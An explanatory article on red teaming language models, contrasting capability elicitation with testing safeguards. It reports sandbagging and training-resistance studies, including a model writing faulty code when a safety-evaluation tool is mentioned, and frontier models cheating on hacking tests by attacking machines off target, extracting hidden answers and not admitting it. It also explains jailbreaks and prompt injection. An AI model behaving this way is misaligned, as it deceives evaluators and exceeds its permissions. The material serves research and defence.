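# Red teaming language models, and the difference between testing capabilities and bypassing safeguards

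## What red teaming a language model involves

Red teaming is a deliberate search for a system's failures, usually by testers who act as adversaries. To red team a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, testers mostly write to it. They hold conversations with it, give it tasks and look for replies its developer would not want. AI companies run these tests before and after they release a model, with their own staff or outside experts. Universities and government bodies also run them.

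People use "red teaming" for two activities. One is testing what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can find security flaws in software without help. The other is testing whether someone can get past its safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Neither test can replace the other, because a model that can do something dangerous may still refuse to do it, and a model that refuses nothing may be too weak to do much harm.

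### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The American usage dates from the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes the colour to that Soviet association, which would make the Prussian game more a precedent than a source. The military technique was much the same in either case. Commanders assigned some of their own people to act as the enemy and probe the defences for weaknesses.

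The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s. As Majumdar and colleagues recount, the US National Security Agency (NSA) set up red teams that attacked classified systems as an outsider would and reported the weaknesses they found. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work, and in June 1997 the NSA played the red team in an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the work expanded to include physical break-ins and tricking staff into giving access.

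*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made an early proposal to do the same for AI, but did not settle who should run the exercises or what skills an attacker of AI systems would need. The term stayed obscure among AI researchers until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the White House co-hosted a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. A US executive order that year required companies to share the results of their red-team safety tests, but the government has since rescinded it, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes.

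The term "red teaming" lost part of its older meaning when it was applied to language models. After the DEF CON contest, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University pointed out that a cybersecurity red team breaks into something, whereas the contestants only typed prompts, which is closer to stress-testing software. Majumdar and colleagues object that testers now look for flaws in the model and neglect the organisation and software around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, so that one exercise covers both the model and the ordinary programs it runs with. The objection has some force, because an attacker can steal a model's files without prompting the model, and prompting would not reveal that the files were easy to steal.

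### What counts as breaking a model

When someone red teams a language model, the model always produces some text, and a person then has to decide whether that text is a failure. Success is easier to determine for someone hired to reach a company's payroll database, who either reaches it or does not.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) wrote guardrails for a pilot evaluation of three kinds of chatbot, for television, meal planning and travel. Each guardrail lists what the application may tell a user and what it must withhold. The television chatbot violates its guardrail if it gives away the ending of a series or if it withholds harmless information, such as which other shows the actors have been in. A cautious refusal can therefore be a failure, while in many other exercises any refusal counts in the model's favour.

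*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to defeat a safeguard that a grader counts as successful. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Twenty-three of the papers gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own. In one example from the review, a model asked for fake news produces a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A program that searches for phrases of refusal finds none and records a successful attack, while a human reader may see a joke that could mislead nobody.

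To measure how much the choice of grader matters, Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 replies, from two models under one attack, to eight automated graders. The attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader and the model, and two graders ranked the models in opposite order. Some of the differences came from errors (one grader flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs), and some came from different definitions of harm. A headline that testers "broke" a model therefore means little unless they state what they counted as a success.

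### The layers of a deployed system

A person typing into a chatbot is dealing with several things at once, and a failure may lie in any of them.

The lowest layer is the base model, a network trained on a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The developer also puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's first message. Separate models called classifiers check prompts or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Developers monitor accounts for patterns of misuse across many conversations and can restrict or close an account.

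OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats as layers of safeguards. These layers interact; for example, the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, requests flagged by the cybersecurity classifiers go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as the older model on such tasks. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, this "fallback" gives the user a weaker model's answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%,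 mostly to help people with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

An unguarded model is a version with reduced refusals or disabled classifiers that a developer makes available to authorised testers. The missing safeguards vary from case to case, so the label can easily mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example. The two products have the same weights, but Fable is for the public, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The card at one point describes Mythos as having no safeguards, yet it also reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. Mythos therefore lacks some of the outer layers but keeps its refusal training. The card also mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards of any kind,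 including refusals. Testers who report a result from "the unguarded model" need to say which version they used.

### The steps of an exercise

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the choices an organiser faces, based on the company's tests with outside experts since 2022. NIST's television chatbot is a small enough case to use as a running example.

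The organiser begins by setting the scope and writing a threat model, a statement of who might attack, why, and with what skill, access and budget. Ahmad and colleagues reduce this to a question for each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) adds that organisers should decide beforehand which artifact they are testing, which vulnerability they are looking for and how they will judge success. In NIST's case, the artifact was the chatbot and the vulnerability was the leaking of plot spoilers, a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information.

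The choice of testers depends on the scope. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, misinformation and bias mattered more, which called for different testers. Outside testers may be individual specialists, academic groups, commercial firms or members of the public competing for prizes. They bring knowledge the company lacks and have less incentive to overlook flaws in its product. Internal teams can start sooner and handle material that the company is unwilling to show outsiders.

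Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, each of which misses different problems. Their term "mitigations" refers to the safeguards described in the previous section.

| Version the testers receive | What they can study | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without mitigations | Early signs of capability; the risk before any safeguard | The safety of the eventual product; often also the model's full ability |
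| Before release, with some mitigations | Trained refusals; abilities that come from later training | The safety of the eventual product |
| Before release, with model-level and system-level mitigations | System-level safeguards as well | Possibly policy enforcement, detection and response |
| After release | The whole system as users meet it, including connected tools | The chance to find a problem before users do |

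Testers who want to see the most a model can do may learn less from a version fresh from its initial training than from a later one. The early version has the fewest safeguards, but it is also harder to use and less helpful.

Testers receive written instructions that describe the system, its safeguards, the risks to concentrate on and how to record findings. Organisers looking for unknown risks keep the instructions open-ended, while those with a specific concern name the threat and prescribe a format. NIST told its red teamers to "reveal vulnerabilities" and to make the guardrails fail, and explained what a failure would look like for each chatbot. Testers can send prompts in bulk through an API, or use the consumer product to see what an ordinary user would see.

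Testers record their attempts as they work. At OpenAI, the record usually includes the prompt, the reply, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasoning behind the rating. NIST used a questionnaire to ask each tester how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded and how much effort it took. The answers give some idea of whether a casual user could cause the same failure.

Someone then grades the results. In the NIST pilot, annotators judged whether a guardrail had failed. Across all the kinds of test, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times, even though NIST had written the guardrails down in advance. At OpenAI, staff first check whether an existing policy covers an example. If none does, they must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Red teaming of GPT-4o, for instance, showed that the model would occasionally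 imitate the user's voice in its replies, a clear failure that could happen without an attacker trying to cause it.

The organiser reports the findings to the people who can act on them, and they fix the problems. Testers of the DALL-E image generators found a class of prompts that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. The last step is to test again. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and with new automated attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to prevent. Rerunning old attacks shows whether known weaknesses are still fixed, but only new attacks can reveal new weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without these fixes and retests merely performative.

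### Human and automated testers

Two studies from 2022 established the main ways of producing the attempts.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) used one language model to attack another, a chatbot that the AI company DeepMind had built on a model of 280 billion parameters. The attacking model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The simplest version of the method produced half a million questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, drew offensive replies.

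The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that led to offensive answers. At the strongest setting, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had concentrated on one weakness. Penalising the question-writer for straying too far from its starting behaviour restored some variety but lowered the success rate. How large to make the penalty depends on whether the organiser wants to cover many kinds of failure or imitate a determined attacker.

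In September 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, for which they recruited 324 crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker chatted with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement. They tested three sizes of model with different safety measures. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference to the others. At every size, the hardest models to attack were those that generated sixteen replies and kept only the least harmful, partly because they were evasive.

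The study describes several limits of red teaming with crowdworkers. Roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers, who were paid by the task, filled in one template over and over. Nobody tried to get malicious code out of the models, although the models had been trained on code. The researchers also did not know whether a worker who asked about explosives could tell a correct answer from an invented one. When reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, their agreement on whether an attack had worked was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

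Automation does not solve that last problem, because the classifier that identifies failures also makes mistakes, thousands of them. The two methods also tend to produce different kinds of questions. Perez and colleagues compared their machine-written questions with a set written earlier by paid human adversaries, and found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the machine's. People tended to provoke the chatbot, while the machine more often found innocent-looking questions that led to bad replies.

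Companies now combine human and automated red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues describe people writing an initial set of prompts, which a model then expands. By 2026, automated attackers were doing some of the most demanding work. OpenAI used them intensively on GPT-5.6 to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across most of the requests a safeguard is meant to block. OpenAI still tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from human red teamers.

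### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items. If a model fails *k* of *n* items, *k*/*n* estimates how often it would fail on similar items, and anyone can compare models by testing them on the same set. NIST calls this "model testing" and distinguishes it from red teaming, where people choose their prompts as they go, and from field testing, where people use the application for ordinary purposes.

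Red teamers follow up on promising replies. This makes the search efficient, but it means that the fraction of replies that are failures is not a general estimate of how often the model fails. In the 2022 chatbot study, the same chatbot failed on 3.7% of one program's questions and on more than 40% of another's. Neither number measures how often it would offend an ordinary user. A red teamer can establish that a failure exists, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists, because the next tester might look somewhere else. CSET (2025) therefore advises reading the results as a snapshot under specific conditions rather than an assurance of safety.

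Fixed prompts and red teaming can also give different results for the same system. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, a model had seemed much less toxic when it was given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic saw no discernible benefit against live attackers, possibly because the fixed prompts were less adversarial. In the NIST pilot, the travel chatbot scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.88 under red teaming, on a ten-point scale where higher means riskier. Well-chosen fixed prompts can also expose a weakness that improvising testers miss, as with the pilot's meal planner, which scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and only 3.39 under red teaming.

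### Two aims under one name

NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* gives the broadest current definition: a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The 2023 executive order used nearly the same words. A safeguard that fails is clearly a flaw under this definition, and a dangerous capability could be one too. For its pilot, NIST used a much narrower definition that covers safeguards but not capabilities. Under that definition, red teaming evaluates whether an application keeps to its guardrails when people prompt it adversarially or stress-test it.

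In its report on a workshop of specialists from government, universities and industry, CSET says that an AI red team is commonly understood to try to "break" a model by getting unwanted outputs from it. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance on a task so that testers can estimate its capability. CSET finds the boundary between red teaming and capability elicitation "particularly unclear". People often use the two terms interchangeably, though not everyone in the field accepts this.

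OpenAI's list of areas for testing includes both aims. For natural sciences and cybersecurity, Ahmad and colleagues would have testers ask what the model can currently do and whether that changes the risk. For violence and self-harm, they would have testers ask whether the model refuses. A refusal hinders a chemist who is trying to learn what the model knows, but it is a result in itself for a tester working on self-harm.

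## Testing what a model can do

A model's capability is what it can do under the conditions most favourable to success. It is therefore an upper bound on how the model performs in ordinary use, where people often write vague requests and give up early. Testers have to infer this bound from how the model did on particular tasks, with particular prompts and tools.

A genuine success shows that a model can do that task. If a model finds a security flaw that nobody told it about, it can find flaws of that kind, however odd the prompt that led there. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, given it no way to run code or stopped it too soon. When testers do not get a model's best work, the test scores it below its real capability, a problem called under-elicitation.

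*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit it, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability itself. For translating French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, whereas showing that it lacks the capability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

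This definition excludes abilities that a little extra training would bring out. That may be acceptable if outsiders can only prompt the model, but it is a serious gap if anyone can download the weights and train the model further.

### Getting a model's best work

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual methods of elicitation. It cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The methods range from rewording a question to retraining the model, so some take far more resources than others. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a scheme in which testers start with quick automated tests. They move on to elicitation by hand, and then to weeks of expert work, only if the early results are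 worrying or surprising.

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. Testers may ask the model to plan before it answers, or to split a task into parts. They can also put a few solved problems before the real one to show the model what a good answer looks like, but someone has to be able to write those solutions. Details that ought to be irrelevant can also affect the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

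Tools and agent software take more work to build. A model that can only write text can't run its own program to see whether it crashes, so testers give it a command line or internet access, together with software, known as a scaffold or harness, that returns the results to the model and lets it continue. The effect can be large. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and close to full marks with a custom one. The standard score is better for comparing models, but the custom score is closer to the upper bound of what the model can do.

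Giving a model more time also helps. Testers usually measure this time in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to change a judgement about its risk. The average run at the full budget cost around $10, but testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each run several times.

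Older models gained less from the extra budget because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. AISI also warns that the finding may not extend beyond hacking, since other results suggest it does not hold for all software engineering tasks. Irregular proposes deciding when to stop by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and rises again at large ones, where the model spends tokens on attempts it has already ruined. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for most purposes, though a rich and patient attacker might well exceed it.

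Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, requires access to the model's weights or to a training service run by the developer. It changes the model, so testers have to consider whether they have revealed an ability or taught a new one.

The last method is to remove the refusals. AISI includes bypassing safeguards among its ways of eliciting capabilities, because a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could do the task. With the developer's permission, testers can instead use a version without safeguards. For example, OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version to test.

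AISI said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a model as a well-motivated actor could. One response is to add a safety margin to test results, which METR (2024) recommended to allow for improvements that the developer might make before the next test, or that outsiders might make after stealing the weights. METR began to study how large the margin should be by measuring how much modest extra effort improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

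### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Testers can also simply let the model try again. Suppose it has probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (*p* = 0.05) has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts (*k* = 20). Twenty failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 14% chance of success per attempt would still fail all twenty about 5% of the time.

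The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) states in deriving it. These assumptions are reasonable when a model starts afresh on the same problem each time, but they fail if the model can see its earlier attempts and repeats their mistakes or learns from them. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) includes a version with correlated attempts.

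A more common mistake is to use an average success rate as if it applied to every problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is 5%, and applying the formula to that average predicts that it will solve about 64% of the problems within twenty attempts. It will actually solve about 44%, and it can never solve more than 50%. The correct procedure, set out in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), is to apply the formula to each problem and then average the results. For any one problem, the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially with *k*. Across a whole test, the unsolved share often shrinks much more slowly, because the remaining problems are the hard ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved rose along a fairly regular curve for most of the models and tasks it tested.

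The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. This is easy in a hacking exercise, where the model either finds the hidden string or does not. But twenty candidate plans for a laboratory experiment are much less useful to someone who cannot tell which would work.

Evaluators now run some hard tests repeatedly and report how often the model succeeds. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If the true success rate for the second is 30%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once.

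### Checking elicitation against a hidden ability

When elicitation does not reveal an ability, testers cannot tell whether the model lacks it or the method failed to bring it out. To test elicitation methods, researchers build models with a known ability, hide it, and see which methods recover it.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models to test whether they could recover a hidden capability. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the model's true capability with the password, then tried to reach the same score without it. The tasks included programming, school-competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding a mistake in code.

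Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. A large gap remained on the code critiques, probably because the model could not imitate the demonstrations closely. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from a mediocre model made the locked model better than the mediocre one but often left it far below its real ability. The researchers concluded that this shortfall weakens evaluations that fine-tune a new model on the answers of an older one.

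They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This recovered most of the ability in programming and code critiques. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were hardly any correct answers to reward.

These locks were fairly shallow. When the researchers trained small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. A password is also a simple rule, and an ability hidden for some other reason might depend on context in more complicated ways.

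*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more techniques, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026), methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

In both studies the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the testers did not. A model sandbags when it performs below its capability on a test, either by its own strategy or because someone trained it to. One team at AISI and its partner organisations prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

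The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance, but it also raised the scores of some honest models, so the team still could not tell which models had been sandbagging. This matters less for estimating capability, because the tester wants the highest score regardless of what was holding the model back.

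The demonstration had to come from the test the models were sandbagging on. Training them on tasks where they were not sandbagging did little, and neither did training them not to refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that demonstrations from a subject that the lock did not cover were not very effective. The remedy is therefore least dependable for tasks that no available expert can do, because nobody can write the demonstration.

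### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, so it would be the natural choice for tasks that lack them. But it works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer. Jang and colleagues studied what happens when a model avoids producing good answers, a behavior they call exploration hacking.

In one training method, the model makes several attempts at each question. Training reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it, in proportion to the difference. If every attempt gets the same score, there are no differences and the model learns nothing about the task. A model could therefore resist training by getting the same score on every attempt, even if its answers were not all wrong.

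Researchers trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model to choose wrong answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 25%, the level of chance, to over 50%. Another version, trained to choose the shortest answer, followed that rule less reliably after reinforcement learning, but its accuracy did not improve. In a separate programming task, a version that was only told to underperform recovered within 100 steps of training, while a version trained to underperform kept doing so for more than 500.

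Other versions hid their ability only when a test seemed to be under way. One wrote subtly faulty code whenever the task mentioned a program that AISI uses for safety evaluations. It passed about 20% of the checks then and about 65% otherwise. Reinforcement learning failed to close the gap if the researchers had thoroughly trained this habit into the model, but about 100 steps of fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model did close it.

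The resistance was also fairly easy to spot. A monitoring model could distinguish these models from incapable ones by their answers alone. Adding a little random noise to the weights improved the sandbagging models' performance for a time, whereas it only makes an ordinary model worse. The researchers expected the resistance to be easy to detect because they had directly trained the models to sandbag, and the models reasoned openly about doing so. A model that developed the strategy by itself might be harder to catch.

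Jang and colleagues therefore also looked for the behaviour in commercial models that had not been trained to show it. It was rare when the prompt said only that the model was undergoing reinforcement learning. When the prompt also encouraged strategic reasoning and supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that drop was ordinary sandbagging, such as withholding dangerous information, that did not involve reasoning about the training. In another version, twelve models could learn about their situation from files they found. They showed the behaviour in 17.9% of trials with the least information and 23.3% with the most. Many models reasoned about the training but did not act on it, so the researchers conclude that they lacked the inclination to do so.

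More recent work looks for the hidden ability inside the model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They prompted four models to answer 400 general-knowledge questions honestly and then to get them wrong. Groups of heads that normally vary together did so less when the model was sandbagging, in every combination of model and grouping method. Switching off the most affected heads recovered more accuracy than switching off random ones did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the researchers found those heads by comparing the same model when it was honest and when it was sandbagging, and a tester who only suspects sandbagging may have no honest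 state to compare.

### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overestimate a model's ability. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the model will score higher than it would on new tasks. AISI deals with this by using separate tasks for refining prompts and for scoring. Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, which is harder to prevent.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that takes a shortcut the task should not permit. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The tasks were hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden string in a simulated system and was allowed to break into only the designated target.

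*Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, published by The Decoder, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions and attacking machines other than the target. In incidents in July 2026, agents being tested acted on real systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which the British institute, AISI, interprets as a sign that how developers train a model substantially influences whether it cheats.

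AISI used another language model as a monitor to find the attempts. The monitor read the whole record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning where available, and labelled both the run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its labels with cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The percentages include failed attempts, and they are lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some attempts. AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

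Simpler ways of detecting cheating did not work well. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

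METR (2026) ran into the same problem on a larger scale when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then calculates a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the human completion time of tasks that the model can do half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

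| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | None given; outside the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and none of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure ignores that the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs where the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6's and would make the model look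 less capable than Claude Mythos.

METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR suspects that how the task instructions are worded affects how often a model cheats. If so, clearer instructions might produce more usable data, and a high rate of cheating would be partly due to the test.

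### Hard and long tasks without safeguards

Much capability testing uses tasks that safeguards wouldn't block, such as solving abstract puzzles or writing ordinary programs, so testers can make the tasks harder or longer until the model fails.

The difficulty lately has been making the tasks hard enough. Once a model reaches the top of a test, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. AISI's hacking tests show this problem, although safeguards can matter there. The longest task in its main set would take an expert 12 hours. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. AISI keeps the limit this low because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon, which it uses to compare models over time. It knows that the resulting figure is too low. Axios' *AI's hacking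 skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that the security company Armadin got its agents past every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR extended its own tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did less well where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have little reason to refuse either task, but a poor prompt or unsuitable software could still explain part of the failure.

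## Testing whether safeguards hold

Someone testing safeguards wants to know whether a person can get forbidden help from the system, and how much time, money and skill that takes.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and universal jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the safeguards exist to prevent. In prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's, so the user is usually the victim. The hidden instructions may ask for something ordinary, like sending a file, which a filter for dangerous topics isn't designed to flag. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks well but prompt injection badly. The security company Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for prompt injection in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

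An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it for each new question, while a single lapse gives them only one answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert would need a universal jailbreak to make something like a chemical weapon. Such a person can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the jailbreak has to be reliable. It also has to work on nearly all of the many steps involved and produce answers specific enough to follow.

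Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how quickly an attacker's chance of full success falls as a task requires more steps. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise it close to 100%. The model is only an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

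A narrow jailbreak can be dangerous if it unlocks the one kind of help an attacker needs. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions an alleged jailbreak that worked only for cyber tasks but still prompted the US government to intervene.

### A procedure for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

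1. State what the safeguards must achieve. If the usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the requirement is that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards keep attackers away from the system altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.
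3. Gather evidence that they work. This can come from red teaming the whole system or parts of it, from fixed sets of prompts, or from automated attacks. Third parties should either collect some of the evidence or check what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements. AISI would like developers to show this reasoning to outside reviewers and publish a version with sensitive details removed.

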